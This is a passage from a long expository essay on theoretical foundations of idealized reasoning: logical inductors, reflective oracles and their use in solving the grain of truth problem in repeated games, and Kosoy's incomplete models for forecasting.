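Logical inductors are also not dogmatic. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its probability converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. If its price fell towards 0, a trader could spend 50 cents on shares when the price dropped below 1/2, 25 cents when it dropped below 1/4, and so on. The trader would spend at most a dollar and collect ever more shares. Because the axioms never refute the sentence, there would always be a plausible world in which every share pays. The limiting probability is at least C · 2^−κ, where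 C is a fixed positive constant and κ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the sentence. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, the limit also gives positive probability to all of them being true together, even though there are infinitely many.

These properties in the limit don't constrain the probabilities a reasoner assigns to a far-off digit of pi before someone computes it. A reasoner could guess wildly about every such digit until the proof arrived and still have perfect beliefs in the limit.

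### Beliefs that arrive before the proofs

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem they call provability induction. If a program can efficiently write out a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on, then P_n(φ_n), the price of the nth theorem on day n, converges to 1, even if the theorems' proofs are enormously long.

Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. The only way to prove it for input n is to run the program, which takes longer as n grows. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" takes almost no time to write. For large enough n, a logical inductor gives the nth such sentence a probability near 1 by day n, although the deductive process may not finish the calculation until vastly later. If the inductor didn't do this, a trader could keep buying the underpriced sentences and profit when they were proved.

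"Logical Induction" compares this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas without proofs, and Hardy checked them. After checking enough, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof.

Logical inductors learn relations between sentences in the same way. The probabilities that the program outputs 0, 1 and 2 on input n come to sum to 1, even if nobody yet knows which output is right. If sentences come in groups of seven and exactly three in each group are true, the seven probabilities in each group come to sum to 3. In general, the probabilities come to satisfy any sequence of linear inequalities that holds among the sentences' truth values, as long as an efficient program can generate the sequence.

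### The right odds when nothing better is available

Many sentences fit no pattern of this kind, and for those a good reasoner relies on frequencies instead. Logical inductors have a calibration property for any sequence of sentences that an efficient algorithm can list and the axioms can prove or disprove. If the fraction of true sentences converges among those assigned a probability of about 0.80 on their own day (day n for the nth sentence), it converges to about 0.80.

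A reasoner can fake calibration by assigning 0.80 to a few statements it is certain of, to offset poorer guesses at the same probability. A further theorem rules this out. For every infinite selection from the sequence that an efficient method can make, even one that looks at the reasoner's probabilities, the average gap between probability and truth converges to zero, if it converges at all.

That last condition is necessary. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each block are either all true or all false, depending on whether some far-off digit of pi is even. A reasoner that cannot predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of one half. But partway through a long block of truths, most of the sentences so far will be true, so its probabilities will look much too low. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the average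 gap repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to zero.

The theorem on pseudorandom sequences gives the answer for pi. The nth sentence in the sequence is "digit number A(n) of pi is a 7", where A(n) grows so fast that nobody can compute the digit by day n. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency one tenth if a tenth of the sentences are true in every infinite selection that an efficient method can make, again including methods that use the prices. If it is, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 0.10. If the price kept falling below 0.09, a trader could buy at those times and gain more than a cent per share on average, because about one share in ten would pay a dollar.

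The theorem assumes that the digits are hard to predict. If an efficient method for predicting them exists, a logical inductor will learn to use it. This closely matches the ordinary intuition that one tenth is the right probability unless someone knows a better way to guess. The criterion therefore rules out wild guesses across the sequence as a whole, but not a wild guess about a particular digit on a particular day.

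### Learning from observation

A logical inductor can also learn about the physical world. Add to the language new symbols b_1, b_2, b_3 and so on, about which the axioms are silent, and let each stand for one observed bit. Let M be the universal semimeasure, a formal version of Solomonoff's mixture of programs. (It is a "semimeasure" because its probabilities can sum to less than 1.) Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for some positive constant C and every finite string of bits σ,

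P_∞(σ) > C · M(σ).

The total surprise of the limiting beliefs therefore exceeds that of Solomonoff's mixture by at most log₂(1/C) bits, however long the data sequence is. They have Solomonoff's guarantees and also handle mathematical uncertainty.

The reverse inequality fails for every constant. The limit P_∞ gives positive probability to the set of consistent completions of the axioms of arithmetic, while M gives this set probability zero. M is approximable from below, so if it gave the set positive probability, a program drawing random bits could produce one of these completions with positive probability, which is impossible. This argument does not apply to P_∞, which is only limit-computable.

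A user can add a new axiom or observation by ordinary conditioning. The probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1 for days when the prices are still inconsistent. These conditional probabilities form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus ψ.

### Beliefs about its own beliefs

A logical inductor is a program, so sentences of arithmetic can describe its probabilities, and it has to assign probabilities to those sentences too. Over time, it becomes accurate about its own current probabilities. On day n, it assigns a probability close to 1 to the claim that its current probability for φ_n lies between two bounds if that claim is true by a clear margin, and close to 0 if it is false by a clear margin. The required margin shrinks to zero as n grows, but some margin is necessary because of sentences like χ, whose probabilities are almost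 exactly at a threshold.

A logical inductor also comes to trust its later beliefs. In a weak form, this means that the probability it gives a sentence today equals the probability it expects to give that sentence on some later day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, shows why this condition is not enough. A reasoner could give a sentence φ a probability of one half, and expect that it will later be certain of φ if φ is false and certain of its negation if φ is true. Its expected later probability is also one half, so it meets the condition even though it does not trust its future self.

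The stronger theorem rules this out. Roughly, if a logical inductor learns that its later probability for φ will be above p, it gives φ a probability of at least about p now. The exceptions are self-referential sentences. If χ is true only when its later probability is below 0.50, a reasoner that learns the later probability is above 0.50 should conclude that χ is false. The theorem allows for this by giving the present reasoner only blurred knowledge of its later probabilities, just as continuity blurs the prices for traders.

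Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out this degree of self-trust for formal theories. No consistent, sufficiently strong theory can prove, for every sentence, that the sentence is true if the theory proves it. A logical inductor avoids the problem by being highly confident instead of certain. It also becomes confident that the axioms of arithmetic produce no contradiction in proofs of bounded length. For any computable function f, the probability it assigns on day n to there being no such proof of f(n) symbols or fewer approaches 1 as n grows. But its probability that arithmetic is consistent for proofs of every length stays strictly between 0 and 1 in the limit, because the axioms neither prove nor disprove that claim.

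### One requirement, many old demands

Earlier researchers usually achieved only one or two of these properties. In 1950 the statistician I. J. Good recognized that the laws of probability require logical omniscience, and proposed a weaker form of coherence. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that a reasoner should be required to consider A no more probable than B only once it has proved that A implies B. This leaves open what to believe before the proof, which is what a reasoner needs to know when estimating a far-off digit of pi.

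More recent methods had other gaps. Markov logic networks, which attach probabilities to logical formulas in a large graph, would need a node for every intermediate state of a computation, so predicting a program with one would be hardly easier than running it. Logical induction also solves together the two subproblems that MIRI could solve only separately in April 2016. Its theorems imply all of inductive coherence, the earlier criterion for logical relations, and "Logical Induction" describes its own criterion as much stronger.

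Garrabrant and colleagues collect seventeen demands that people have made of a good reasoner, and judge their own result against each of them.

| | A good reasoner should … | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | use a computable method | Yes |
| 2 | have coherent beliefs in the limit | Yes |
| 3 | have roughly coherent beliefs along the way | Yes |
| 4 | use frequencies where it knows nothing better | Yes |
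| 5 | be calibrated | Yes |
| 6 | avoid extreme beliefs without proof | Yes |
| 7 | give positive probability to every consistent theory that a program can list | Yes |
| 8 | do as well as Solomonoff induction, given time | Yes |
| 9 | have conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Yes |
| 10 | know what it believes | Yes |
| 11 | trust its future beliefs | Yes |
| 12 | be safe from Dutch books in practice | Yes |
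| 13 | become certain of a universal claim after seeing all its instances | No |
| 14 | run efficiently | No |
| 15 | direct its thinking to the questions that matter for a decision | No |
| 16 | answer sensibly what would follow if a false mathematical claim were true | Unclear |
| 17 | credit a new theory for explaining old evidence | Unclear |

Logical induction fails the thirteenth demand. For example, a logical inductor will not become certain that arithmetic is consistent, however many proofs without a contradiction it is given. This is only a weak objection to logical induction, because no method can satisfy the thirteenth demand together with the first two.

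The next two failures, slowness and lack of direction, are more serious. Nobody can direct the algorithm's computation to a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The algorithm spreads it over whatever its traders trade.

The sixteenth demand concerns questions such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Before Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, a mathematician could have answered that certain unusual elliptic curves would exist, even though logically anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. A logical inductor may well give sensible answers while the proof is still far off, but "Logical Induction" does not prove that it will. This gap matters for any agent that has to judge actions it will not take.

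The standard example of the problem of old evidence is Einstein's theory of gravity, which gained support by explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. An ideal Bayesian has already taken the orbit into account and learns nothing new from it. The philosopher David Corfield, in a comment on Yuan's post, shows how logical uncertainty helps. Suppose someone is 50% sure of a formula for the surface area of a truncated cone, and then learns that it gives the right answer in a special case whose answer they already knew. If they thought there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong but would still pass this test, their confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%, because they have learned that the formula fits the old evidence. Logical inductors can learn facts of this sort, but they come up with new theories only by working through every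 efficient method in turn, which is far from explaining how Einstein found his.

### How far this supports closure

Garrabrant and his colleagues designed their algorithm to meet only the first and twelfth demands, and the other ten then follow. They take this as support for the criterion, just as the Dutch book argument supports the laws of probability by deriving many of them from one principle. They chose which demands to list, and the 2017 account includes only the twelve that logical inductors meet, leaving most of the others to its closing discussion. But they did not invent the demands to suit their result. Most are decades old and come from people with quite different purposes, including Carnap, Savage and Hintikka. It would be surprising if so many of them followed from a criterion that had little to do with good reasoning.

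A second argument also covers properties of good reasoning that nobody has thought of yet. If an efficient method can turn such a property into better predictions, a trader can use that method, and a logical inductor must eventually predict as well or lose money without limit.

Corfield tested this argument on analogy, which he considers central to how mathematicians judge conjectures. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the result, replied that a logical inductor would learn any analogy between two fields that shows up as a correlation between two efficiently listed sequences of sentences. He added that if mathematicians' creative leaps come from a procedure that a polynomial-time program could carry out, a trader could do the same. Mike Shulman, another commenter, doubted that many real analogies can take the form of paired lists. The criterion does have a real limit here. It covers every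 efficient method of prediction, but it guarantees good beliefs about long sequences of similar questions, and mathematicians often care about a single conjecture that resembles nothing else.

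## The case that reflective oracles settle reasoning between agents

The grain of truth problem, unlike logical uncertainty, has a definite criterion for a solution, which is a large class of strategies that contains best replies to beliefs about its own members. The argument that reflective oracles settle the problem is that they yield such a class, and that it includes every computable strategy.

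### The trouble with perfect prediction

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from the game of matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited time, and each has the other's source code. If the second player predicts that the first will show heads, it shows tails. But the first can predict that too, and so would show tails instead. No pair of definite choices allows both players to predict correctly and play to win.

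Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting players randomize. In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, each player shows heads half the time. But this approach has to list the players separately from their environment, although real players are physical parts of it. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted an agent that could treat its opponents as an ordinary part of the environment and still reach equilibrium with them.

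### What the oracle answers

A machine, in this theory, is a program that can flip coins and consult the oracle. For now, let its only possible outputs be 0 and 1. A query consists of a machine T, an input x and a threshold p, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. It amounts to the question "does T output 1 on input x with probability greater than p?" An oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

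- If T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers 1.
- If T outputs 0 on x with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle always answers 0.

In all other cases the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random. Its answers are independent, even when a machine repeats a query, so an oracle is fully described by the probability that it answers 1 to each query.

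The probabilities in the two conditions are T's output probabilities when it runs with this same oracle, so the definition is circular, and it isn't obvious that any oracle satisfies it. If T always halts, the definition leaves the oracle's answer open only when T's probability of outputting 1 is exactly p.

### The machine that does the opposite

A standard programming trick lets a machine contain its own source code. Let D be a machine that asks the oracle whether D outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability r, D outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

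If r were below one half, D would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 1, making r equal to 1. If r were above one half, D would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 0, making r equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so r must be exactly one half, which means every reflective oracle answers this query with a fair coin flip. This satisfies the definition, because D then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the definition allows any answer at that threshold.

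If D asks about a threshold of 0.80 instead, the same reasoning gives 1 − r = 0.80, so the oracle answers 1 a fifth of the time. A logical inductor's price for the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 0.80" also converges to 0.80, but only over many days, whereas a reflective oracle puts D's probability exactly on the threshold from the start.

### Why such an oracle exists

D is only one machine. A reflective oracle has to satisfy the conditions for infinitely many machines at once, and each of them may consult it about the others. To show that this is possible, Fallenstein and colleagues use a large table. It has an entry for every query, which is the probability that the oracle answers 1. It also has an entry for every machine in every state of its computation, which is the probability that the machine will end up outputting 1. Anyone can take such a table and revise it by two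 rules:

1. Set the entry for a query to 1 if the table puts the machine's probability above the threshold, and to 0 if it puts it below. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
2. Set the entry for a machine by looking one step ahead. If it halts now, the entry is its output. If it takes an ordinary step, copy the entry for the state it moves to. If it flips a coin, average the entries for the two possible states. If it consults the oracle, average them in the proportions that the table gives for that query.

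If these rules can leave a table unchanged, the table describes a reflective oracle, because each machine's entry is at least the probability that the machine outputs 1 and at most the probability that it does not output 0.

Brouwer's theorem, which supplies the prices of a logical inductor, does not guarantee that this table exists, because the first rule makes an entry jump from 0 to 1 as a probability passes the threshold. At the threshold itself, the rule also allows every number in between. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers rules that allow a set of revisions instead of a single one. Each set must be non-empty and closed and must contain every average of its members, and a limit of allowed revisions must be an allowed revision of the limit. The two rules meet these conditions, so a version of the theorem for infinitely many dimensions guarantees a table that is an allowed revision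 of itself. For the machine D, the entry in that table is one half, which the first rule allows at the threshold.

### Machines that never stop

Some machines run forever without output, and no program can identify all of them. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 for every threshold below 0.3 and 0 for every threshold above 0.5. Neither condition applies to thresholds from 0.3 to 0.5.

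Wyeth and colleagues use a strict form of the definition, in which the oracle's answers switch from 1 to 0 at a single point q. For T, q can lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. If q is 0.4, the oracle has in effect divided the missing 0.2 equally between the two outputs, and T corresponds to a proper probability distribution that assigns 0.4 to output 1 and 0.6 to output 0.

Any machine can find q by binary search. It queries the oracle about the threshold 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries locate q to within 1/1,024 without running T, which might not stop. The machine can then produce random outputs in the completed proportions. Leike and colleagues had let the oracle randomize anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5, so two searches could end at different points, and they used the average. Their definition covers only machines with two outputs, but the strict form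 extends to any finite number, provided the switching points for all the outputs add up to 1.

Taylor, writing as jessicata (2015) in *Forum Digest*, recalls that in an earlier version of the theory, the oracle answered 0 about any machine that might fail to halt. Fallenstein replaced this rule with a less restrictive one, which made it much simpler to define a form of Solomonoff induction with these oracles.

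Completion also removes an obstacle to forming beliefs about other players. No program can list exactly the machines that always output a move, so a player could not assign prior probabilities to them by going down such a list. With a reflective oracle, the player can list all machines and use the oracle to complete those that sometimes fail to output a move, so every entry is a strategy.

### A program that converges on an oracle

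Kakutani's theorem shows that a reflective oracle exists but gives no way to find one. Leike and colleagues use a search through drafts of an oracle to prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable.

1. List all possible queries. A draft at level k covers the first k of them and gives each a probability that is a multiple of 2^−k.
2. Test the draft by running the machines in those queries for k steps, with the draft in place of the oracle. If a machine runs out of time or asks something the draft doesn't cover, count that run as having no output. This yields lower bounds on how often each machine outputs 0 and 1. If the bounds already require an answer that the draft does not give, reject it.
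3. If the draft passes, look for a draft at the next level that also passes and that changes each earlier probability by at most 2^−(k+1). If there is none, go back and try another draft.

Any reflective oracle, suitably rounded, passes the test at every level, so the search can always go deeper. Each level has only finitely many drafts, so the search can return to it only a finite number of times. The draft at each level therefore eventually stops changing, although an observer cannot tell when, and the sequence of final drafts converges to a reflective oracle.

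The theorem guarantees that one reflective oracle is limit-computable, but many others are not. If a machine never halts, an oracle can complete its output distribution in any way, so some reflective oracles encode probability distributions that no program can even converge on. The theorem also shows that reflective oracles are weaker than halting oracles. No machine can reliably tell whether other programs halt if it must work with whichever reflective oracle it is given. Wyeth and colleagues extended the theorem to machines with any finite number of outputs.

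### How a player chooses

If an agent compares two actions by simulating the world with each, and that world contains another agent that does the same, the endless regress returns. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this by having the agent describe the comparison to the oracle instead of carrying it out.

Let all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a comparison machine E, which runs the world once with action 1 and once with action 0. If the payoffs are u₁ and u₀, E outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. E's overall probability of outputting 1 is therefore greater than one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may randomize, and either choice is optimal. With more than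 two actions, the agent compares the best one so far with the next until none remain.

The agent's program makes a single oracle call and stops, so other agents' comparison machines can run it without an endless regress of players simulating each other.

A variant of matching pennies shows how this leads to an equilibrium. Player 1 gets 2 for a match on heads and 1 for a match on tails. Player 2 gets 1 for a mismatch. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

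| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 shows tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Player 1's payoffs have to be halved to fit between 0 and 1, which does not affect any comparison. Let action 1 be heads for both players, and let a and b be the probabilities that player 1 and player 2 show heads. For player 1, heads is now worth b on average and tails is worth (1 − b)/2. Player 1's comparison machine therefore outputs 1 with probability

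(b − (1 − b)/2 + 1)/2 = (1 + 3b)/4.

For player 2, heads is worth 1 − a and tails is worth a, so player 2's comparison machine outputs 1 with probability

((1 − a) − a + 1)/2 = 1 − a.

Each player does what the oracle answers, so a and b are also the probabilities that the oracle answers 1 to the two queries.

Suppose b is more than 1/3. Then (1 + 3b)/4 is more than 1/2, so the oracle must always tell player 1 to show heads, and a is 1. Player 2's machine then never outputs 1, so the oracle must always tell player 2 to show tails, and b is 0, a contradiction. If b is less than 1/3, the same steps give a = 0 and then b = 1, again a contradiction. So b is exactly 1/3. Since the oracle gives player 2 different answers at different times, the probability that player 2's machine outputs 1 must be exactly at the threshold, so 1 − a = 1/2 and a is 1/2.

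This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Player 2 shows heads only a third of the time because player 1 gains more from a match on heads. Neither player's program contains the number 1/3, and all the randomness in their moves comes from the oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, for any number of players, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the players' queries. Every equilibrium of the game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so when a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the players reach.

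Fallenstein and colleagues also prove a limited converse, in which oracles are built from games. For n queries about machines that consult the oracle only on those same n queries, at most B times each, they construct a game with n(2B + 1) players. Each query has one main player, who randomizes at the rate at which the oracle should answer 1. Each main player has B copies, which stand in for separate calls to the oracle, and B further players whose payoffs force the copies to randomize at the same rate. Any equilibrium of this game gives answers that are reflective on the n queries. This close relationship between equilibria and reflective oracles helps explain why the oracle does so well on a problem about equilibrium.

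### What made a grain of truth so hard to find

In the games above, each player knows its opponents' programs and in effect learns from the oracle how to respond to them. In the grain of truth problem, the players don't initially know each other's strategies.

Kalai and Lehrer proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) that play in a repeated game approaches an equilibrium if the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. The players have to know their own payoffs and see every past move, but they don't need to know anyone else's payoffs. They learn to predict each other for a reason similar to the one behind Solomonoff's bound. A player who gives the truth a weight of w gives every course of play at least w times its true probability, and so cannot keep being surprised forever.

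For over twenty years, nobody found a large class of strategies that met the condition, and adding a single strategy could make a small class fail it. Leike and colleagues give the example of the "cooperate until some round" strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If someone adds tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the class loses its grain of truth because the best reply to the enlarged class is no longer in it.

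John Nachbar's theorems of 1997 and 2005 made the prospects look worse. They apply to repeated games such as matching pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the others and a player who commits to a predictable move will suffer for it. Wyeth and colleagues summarize them as showing that no class of strategies has all four of these properties:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other.
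- Caution and symmetry: simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions, never lead out of the class.
- Purity: for every strategy that randomizes, the class has a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomizing strategy gives more than some fixed probability ε.
- Consistency: each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

Matching pennies roughly illustrates the conflict. Purity implies that the class contains a deterministic version of a player's nearly best reply. Symmetry implies that the class also contains an opponent who works out each move of that version and beats it every time. A player who could learn to predict this opponent would start winning, and so would never have settled on the losing strategy.

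*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) makes the case against learning and assumes nothing about the players' priors. In its example, two people play matching pennies every day for treats. Player B buys player A an ice cream cone if both show heads, and a milk shake if both show tails. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

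Suppose that after ten days B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127. B is willing to randomize only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff at that probability, which requires B's payoffs to satisfy one exact equation. If those payoffs were drawn from a continuous range before the game began, the chance of this is zero. Only finitely many histories are possible by any given day, so B could hold only finitely many predictions, and the chance is zero on every day. The same argument applies to A, so with probability 1, neither player ever randomizes. If both also predicted well, they would face the same contradiction as the two programs that know each other's source code.

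James Jordan first made this argument for the case of short-sighted players. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead and to every method of learning. They conclude that some player's predictions stay substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time, and that play does not settle near an equilibrium. Average behaviour can still resemble an equilibrium. In matching pennies, if each player best-responds to the frequencies of the other's past moves, a rule called fictitious play, the long-run frequencies approach one half, although neither player randomizes.

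Practical learning algorithms don't avoid the problem either. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that they usually assume an environment with fixed rules. Other learners break that assumption because their behaviour changes as they learn. For many of these algorithms, the only positive results with several learners are experimental.

### A class that contains its own best replies

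Fallenstein and colleagues dealt only with games played once. In 2016, Leike and colleagues moved to endless games, where a strategy turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action. They used the class of all strategies that some machine can carry out with the help of a fixed reflective oracle. This class includes every computable strategy, and if the oracle is limit-computable, so is every strategy in the class.

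To have a grain of truth, the class must contain a best reply to the player's beliefs. Rewards in the far future count for less and less, so a machine with the oracle can compute the value of each action to any precision. But estimates alone can't establish a tie, because two values that agree to a thousand decimal places may still differ at the next. The player therefore builds a comparison machine and makes one oracle call, as in the one-round game. This strategy is a best reply and belongs to the class. A deterministic best reply also exists, but it is typically outside the class, because it would have to break ties in a way that no machine with the oracle can.

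The player also needs beliefs that give every strategy in the class some weight. The 2016 paper provides such beliefs about environments, where an environment is everything a single agent faces, including other agents. It then states that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem "immediately implies" convergence in repeated games.

Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, found in 2025 that this step was missing. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is about beliefs over each opponent's strategy. The 2016 paper never explicitly constructs the class of strategies the theorem needs or proves that the theorem's conditions hold. It also claims that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that the earlier paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem.

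To repair this, they construct a strategy ζ (zeta) in the class that represents complete uncertainty about the class. For every strategy π in the class, there is a positive constant c such that ζ gives every sequence of actions at least c times the probability that π gives it. A player who expects an opponent to act like ζ therefore gives some weight to everything the opponent might do.

The obvious candidate for ζ is a weighted average of all the strategies. This works if the weights add up to 1 and a program can compute them to any precision. Weights that favour short programs, like Solomonoff's, add up to less than 1 and can only be approximated from below. Predicting the next action with such weights requires dividing the average probability of the longer history by that of the shorter one. The sampling method that the oracle completes needs to approximate this quotient from below, which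 is impossible because an estimate of the shorter history's probability that is too low makes the quotient too high.

Wyeth and colleagues get around this with a machine Q that has access to its own source code. To predict the next action, Q approximates the numerator from below. For the denominator, it queries the oracle in a binary search for the probability that ζ, the completed version of Q, gives to the history so far. There is no loop because Q never runs itself. The quotient can now be approximated from below, and the oracle completes Q by assigning whatever probability is left over.

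In this setup, all players believe that each opponent acts like ζ, and they play best replies to that belief. These best replies are in the class, so ζ gives all of them some weight, and Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold. It follows that in any infinitely repeated computable game that the players know, for every ε > 0, there is with probability 1 a time after which play closely resembles that of an ε-Nash equilibrium.

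The 2016 claim to have solved the full problem was therefore premature for the repeated games that Kalai and Lehrer had in mind. The correction didn't change the answer, though, because the new proof uses the same oracle and the same way of choosing actions. Its main new ingredient, ζ, follows a method that the 2016 paper had already used for environments.

### How the construction escapes the impossibility results

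The class has three of Nachbar's four properties but lacks purity. Wyeth and colleagues show this with a strategy similar to the machine D, using a list of all machines, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. In round t, the strategy queries the oracle to find which of two actions machine T_t is more likely to take after the history so far, then takes the other one. Every deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list. If one is number 50, for example, the new strategy is certain to take a different action from it in round 50. Purity requires the class to contain a deterministic strategy that takes only actions the new strategy might take, and this argument rules out every candidate.

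Dropping the purity condition is a real solution, because it is the least natural of the four for players who can randomize. In matching pennies, a player gains nothing from a deterministic version of an unpredictable strategy.

Foster and Young's result needs a different reply. It depends on payoffs drawn from a continuous range, while Wyeth and colleagues consider only computable payoffs, of which there are countably many. Exact ties can also occur in their setting, because a player's beliefs include machines that sometimes fail to halt. The oracle completes those machines, and how it does so can make two actions exactly equal in value.

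One can object that this avoids the theorem without overcoming it. For any fixed oracle, a payoff drawn from a continuous range is uncomputable with probability 1, so the positive result holds only for payoffs that Foster and Young's theorem leaves out. But any payoff that someone can write into a program is computable, and it's hard to see why a theory of reasoning should have to cover the others. Together, the two results show how delicate the equilibrium is, with the players randomizing only because the oracle keeps them exactly indifferent.

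### Games the players do not know

All of this assumes that the players know which game they are in. Leike and colleagues use another example of matching pennies to show that a grain of truth is not enough for Bayesian players who must also learn the game. Player 1, who wins on a match, repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails. Player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the time and player 2 one third, though either could win every round by changing strategy.

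The players may never reach an equilibrium, even though both maximize expected reward and both priors give the true environment positive weight. Neither player knows that the game is matching pennies, or even that there is an opponent. Each player's prior can therefore give high probability to a world in which any departure from its present strategy leads to zero reward forever. As long as the present strategy earns some reward, departing from it looks too risky, so neither player tries the experiment that would correct its beliefs. This can't happen in a known repeated game, because players who know their payoffs have no reason to fear losing all future reward.

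For unknown games, Leike and colleagues therefore replace Bayes-optimal players with players who use Thompson sampling. Such a player draws a possible environment and acts as if it were in that environment until only a small fraction of the discounted future remains. If each reward counts for 10% less than the one before and the fraction is a tenth, that takes 22 steps. Because the player draws every possible environment now and then, it keeps trying actions that a Bayes-optimal player would avoid.

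The main theorem combines this with the limit-computable oracle. There are limit-computable strategies for n players such that, in any computable game and for any ε > 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best response converges to 1. The same strategies work in every such game, and the game need not repeat.

The theorem is limited because the players learn only about situations they meet. When players know the game and each other's strategies from the start, the oracle gives them an equilibrium in which everyone would also act optimally after moves that nobody makes, but players who learn by Thompson sampling may still respond badly to such moves. Wyeth and colleagues also require that the player's prior weights add up to 1 and that a program can compute them to any precision. With Solomonoff-style weights, the random draw might never finish.

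### How far this supports closure

Reflective oracles pass the test for this problem. The class of strategies they define is large and contains best replies to beliefs about its own members, and players who hold those beliefs converge to approximate equilibrium in every computable repeated game they know. The test was designed by people who did not write the 2025 paper, and a series of impossibility theorems had given good reason to expect that nothing would pass it.

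Reflective oracles have since helped with agents that predict themselves, a problem they were not made for. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning ahead, and picks the best next step given those predictions. Their results assume that the agent's real strategy is among those it considers possible, but they gave no class of strategies for which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies available with a reflective oracle form such a class. An agent that predicts itself faces the same circularity as two agents that predict each other, and the oracle resolves it in the same way.

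The hardest part of the case to defend is the assumption that all the players consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call it critical and find it hard to justify for real agents, except perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Classical game theory assumes that the players' expectations already agree. A shared oracle reintroduces some of that agreement, although the players can still start with different beliefs about one another.

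## The case for a different theory of belief

Reflective oracles ensure realizability among players who share an oracle, but this doesn't show that a player's hypotheses include the rest of the world. Vanessa Kosoy instead wants an agent to learn whatever its simple hypotheses get right about a world that none of them fully describes. An opposing view is that Solomonoff's predictor, or a close relative of it, can already do this without a new kind of hypothesis.

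### Hypotheses that leave questions open

A Bayesian forecaster can fail to learn a simple pattern when the truth lies outside its class of hypotheses. For example, a forecaster might give probability one half to each of two hypotheses about a stream of bits. Under the first, every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits are coin flips. Under the second, every odd-numbered bit is 0 and the even-numbered bits are coin flips. The actual stream is all zeros. After one bit, the odds are two to one in favour of the second hypothesis, which gave that 0 probability one. After two bits, the odds return to one to one, and the cycle repeats forever. The forecaster therefore gives each even-numbered bit a probability of two thirds of being 0 and never improves, although the first hypothesis predicts all of those bits correctly.

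In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) deals with such cases by using incomplete models as hypotheses. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences, so any mixture of two members is also a member. For example, the rule that every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it corresponds to the set of all distributions under which the rule is certain to hold, however the odd-numbered bits behave. The model doesn't rank its members by likelihood.

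An incomplete model can also restrict probabilities. Suppose each observation is 0, 1 or 2, and the model requires each value to have probability at least 0.1. This model covers any process seen through a noisy sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

Kosoy objects to the two usual ways of judging a forecaster. The first assumes realizability, which in practice means that the world is simpler than the observer. The second assumes nothing about the data and requires only that the forecaster do about as well as its best hypothesis, but it usually gives guarantees only for short-term forecasts. Kosoy's theorem lies between the two. For any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecasting method whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that contains the true distribution. The part of the data that a model leaves unrestricted can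 be arbitrarily complicated, and an adversary may even choose it in response to the forecasts. In the copying example, the forecaster becomes nearly certain that the rule will hold for the next pair of bits and for a pair any fixed number of steps ahead.

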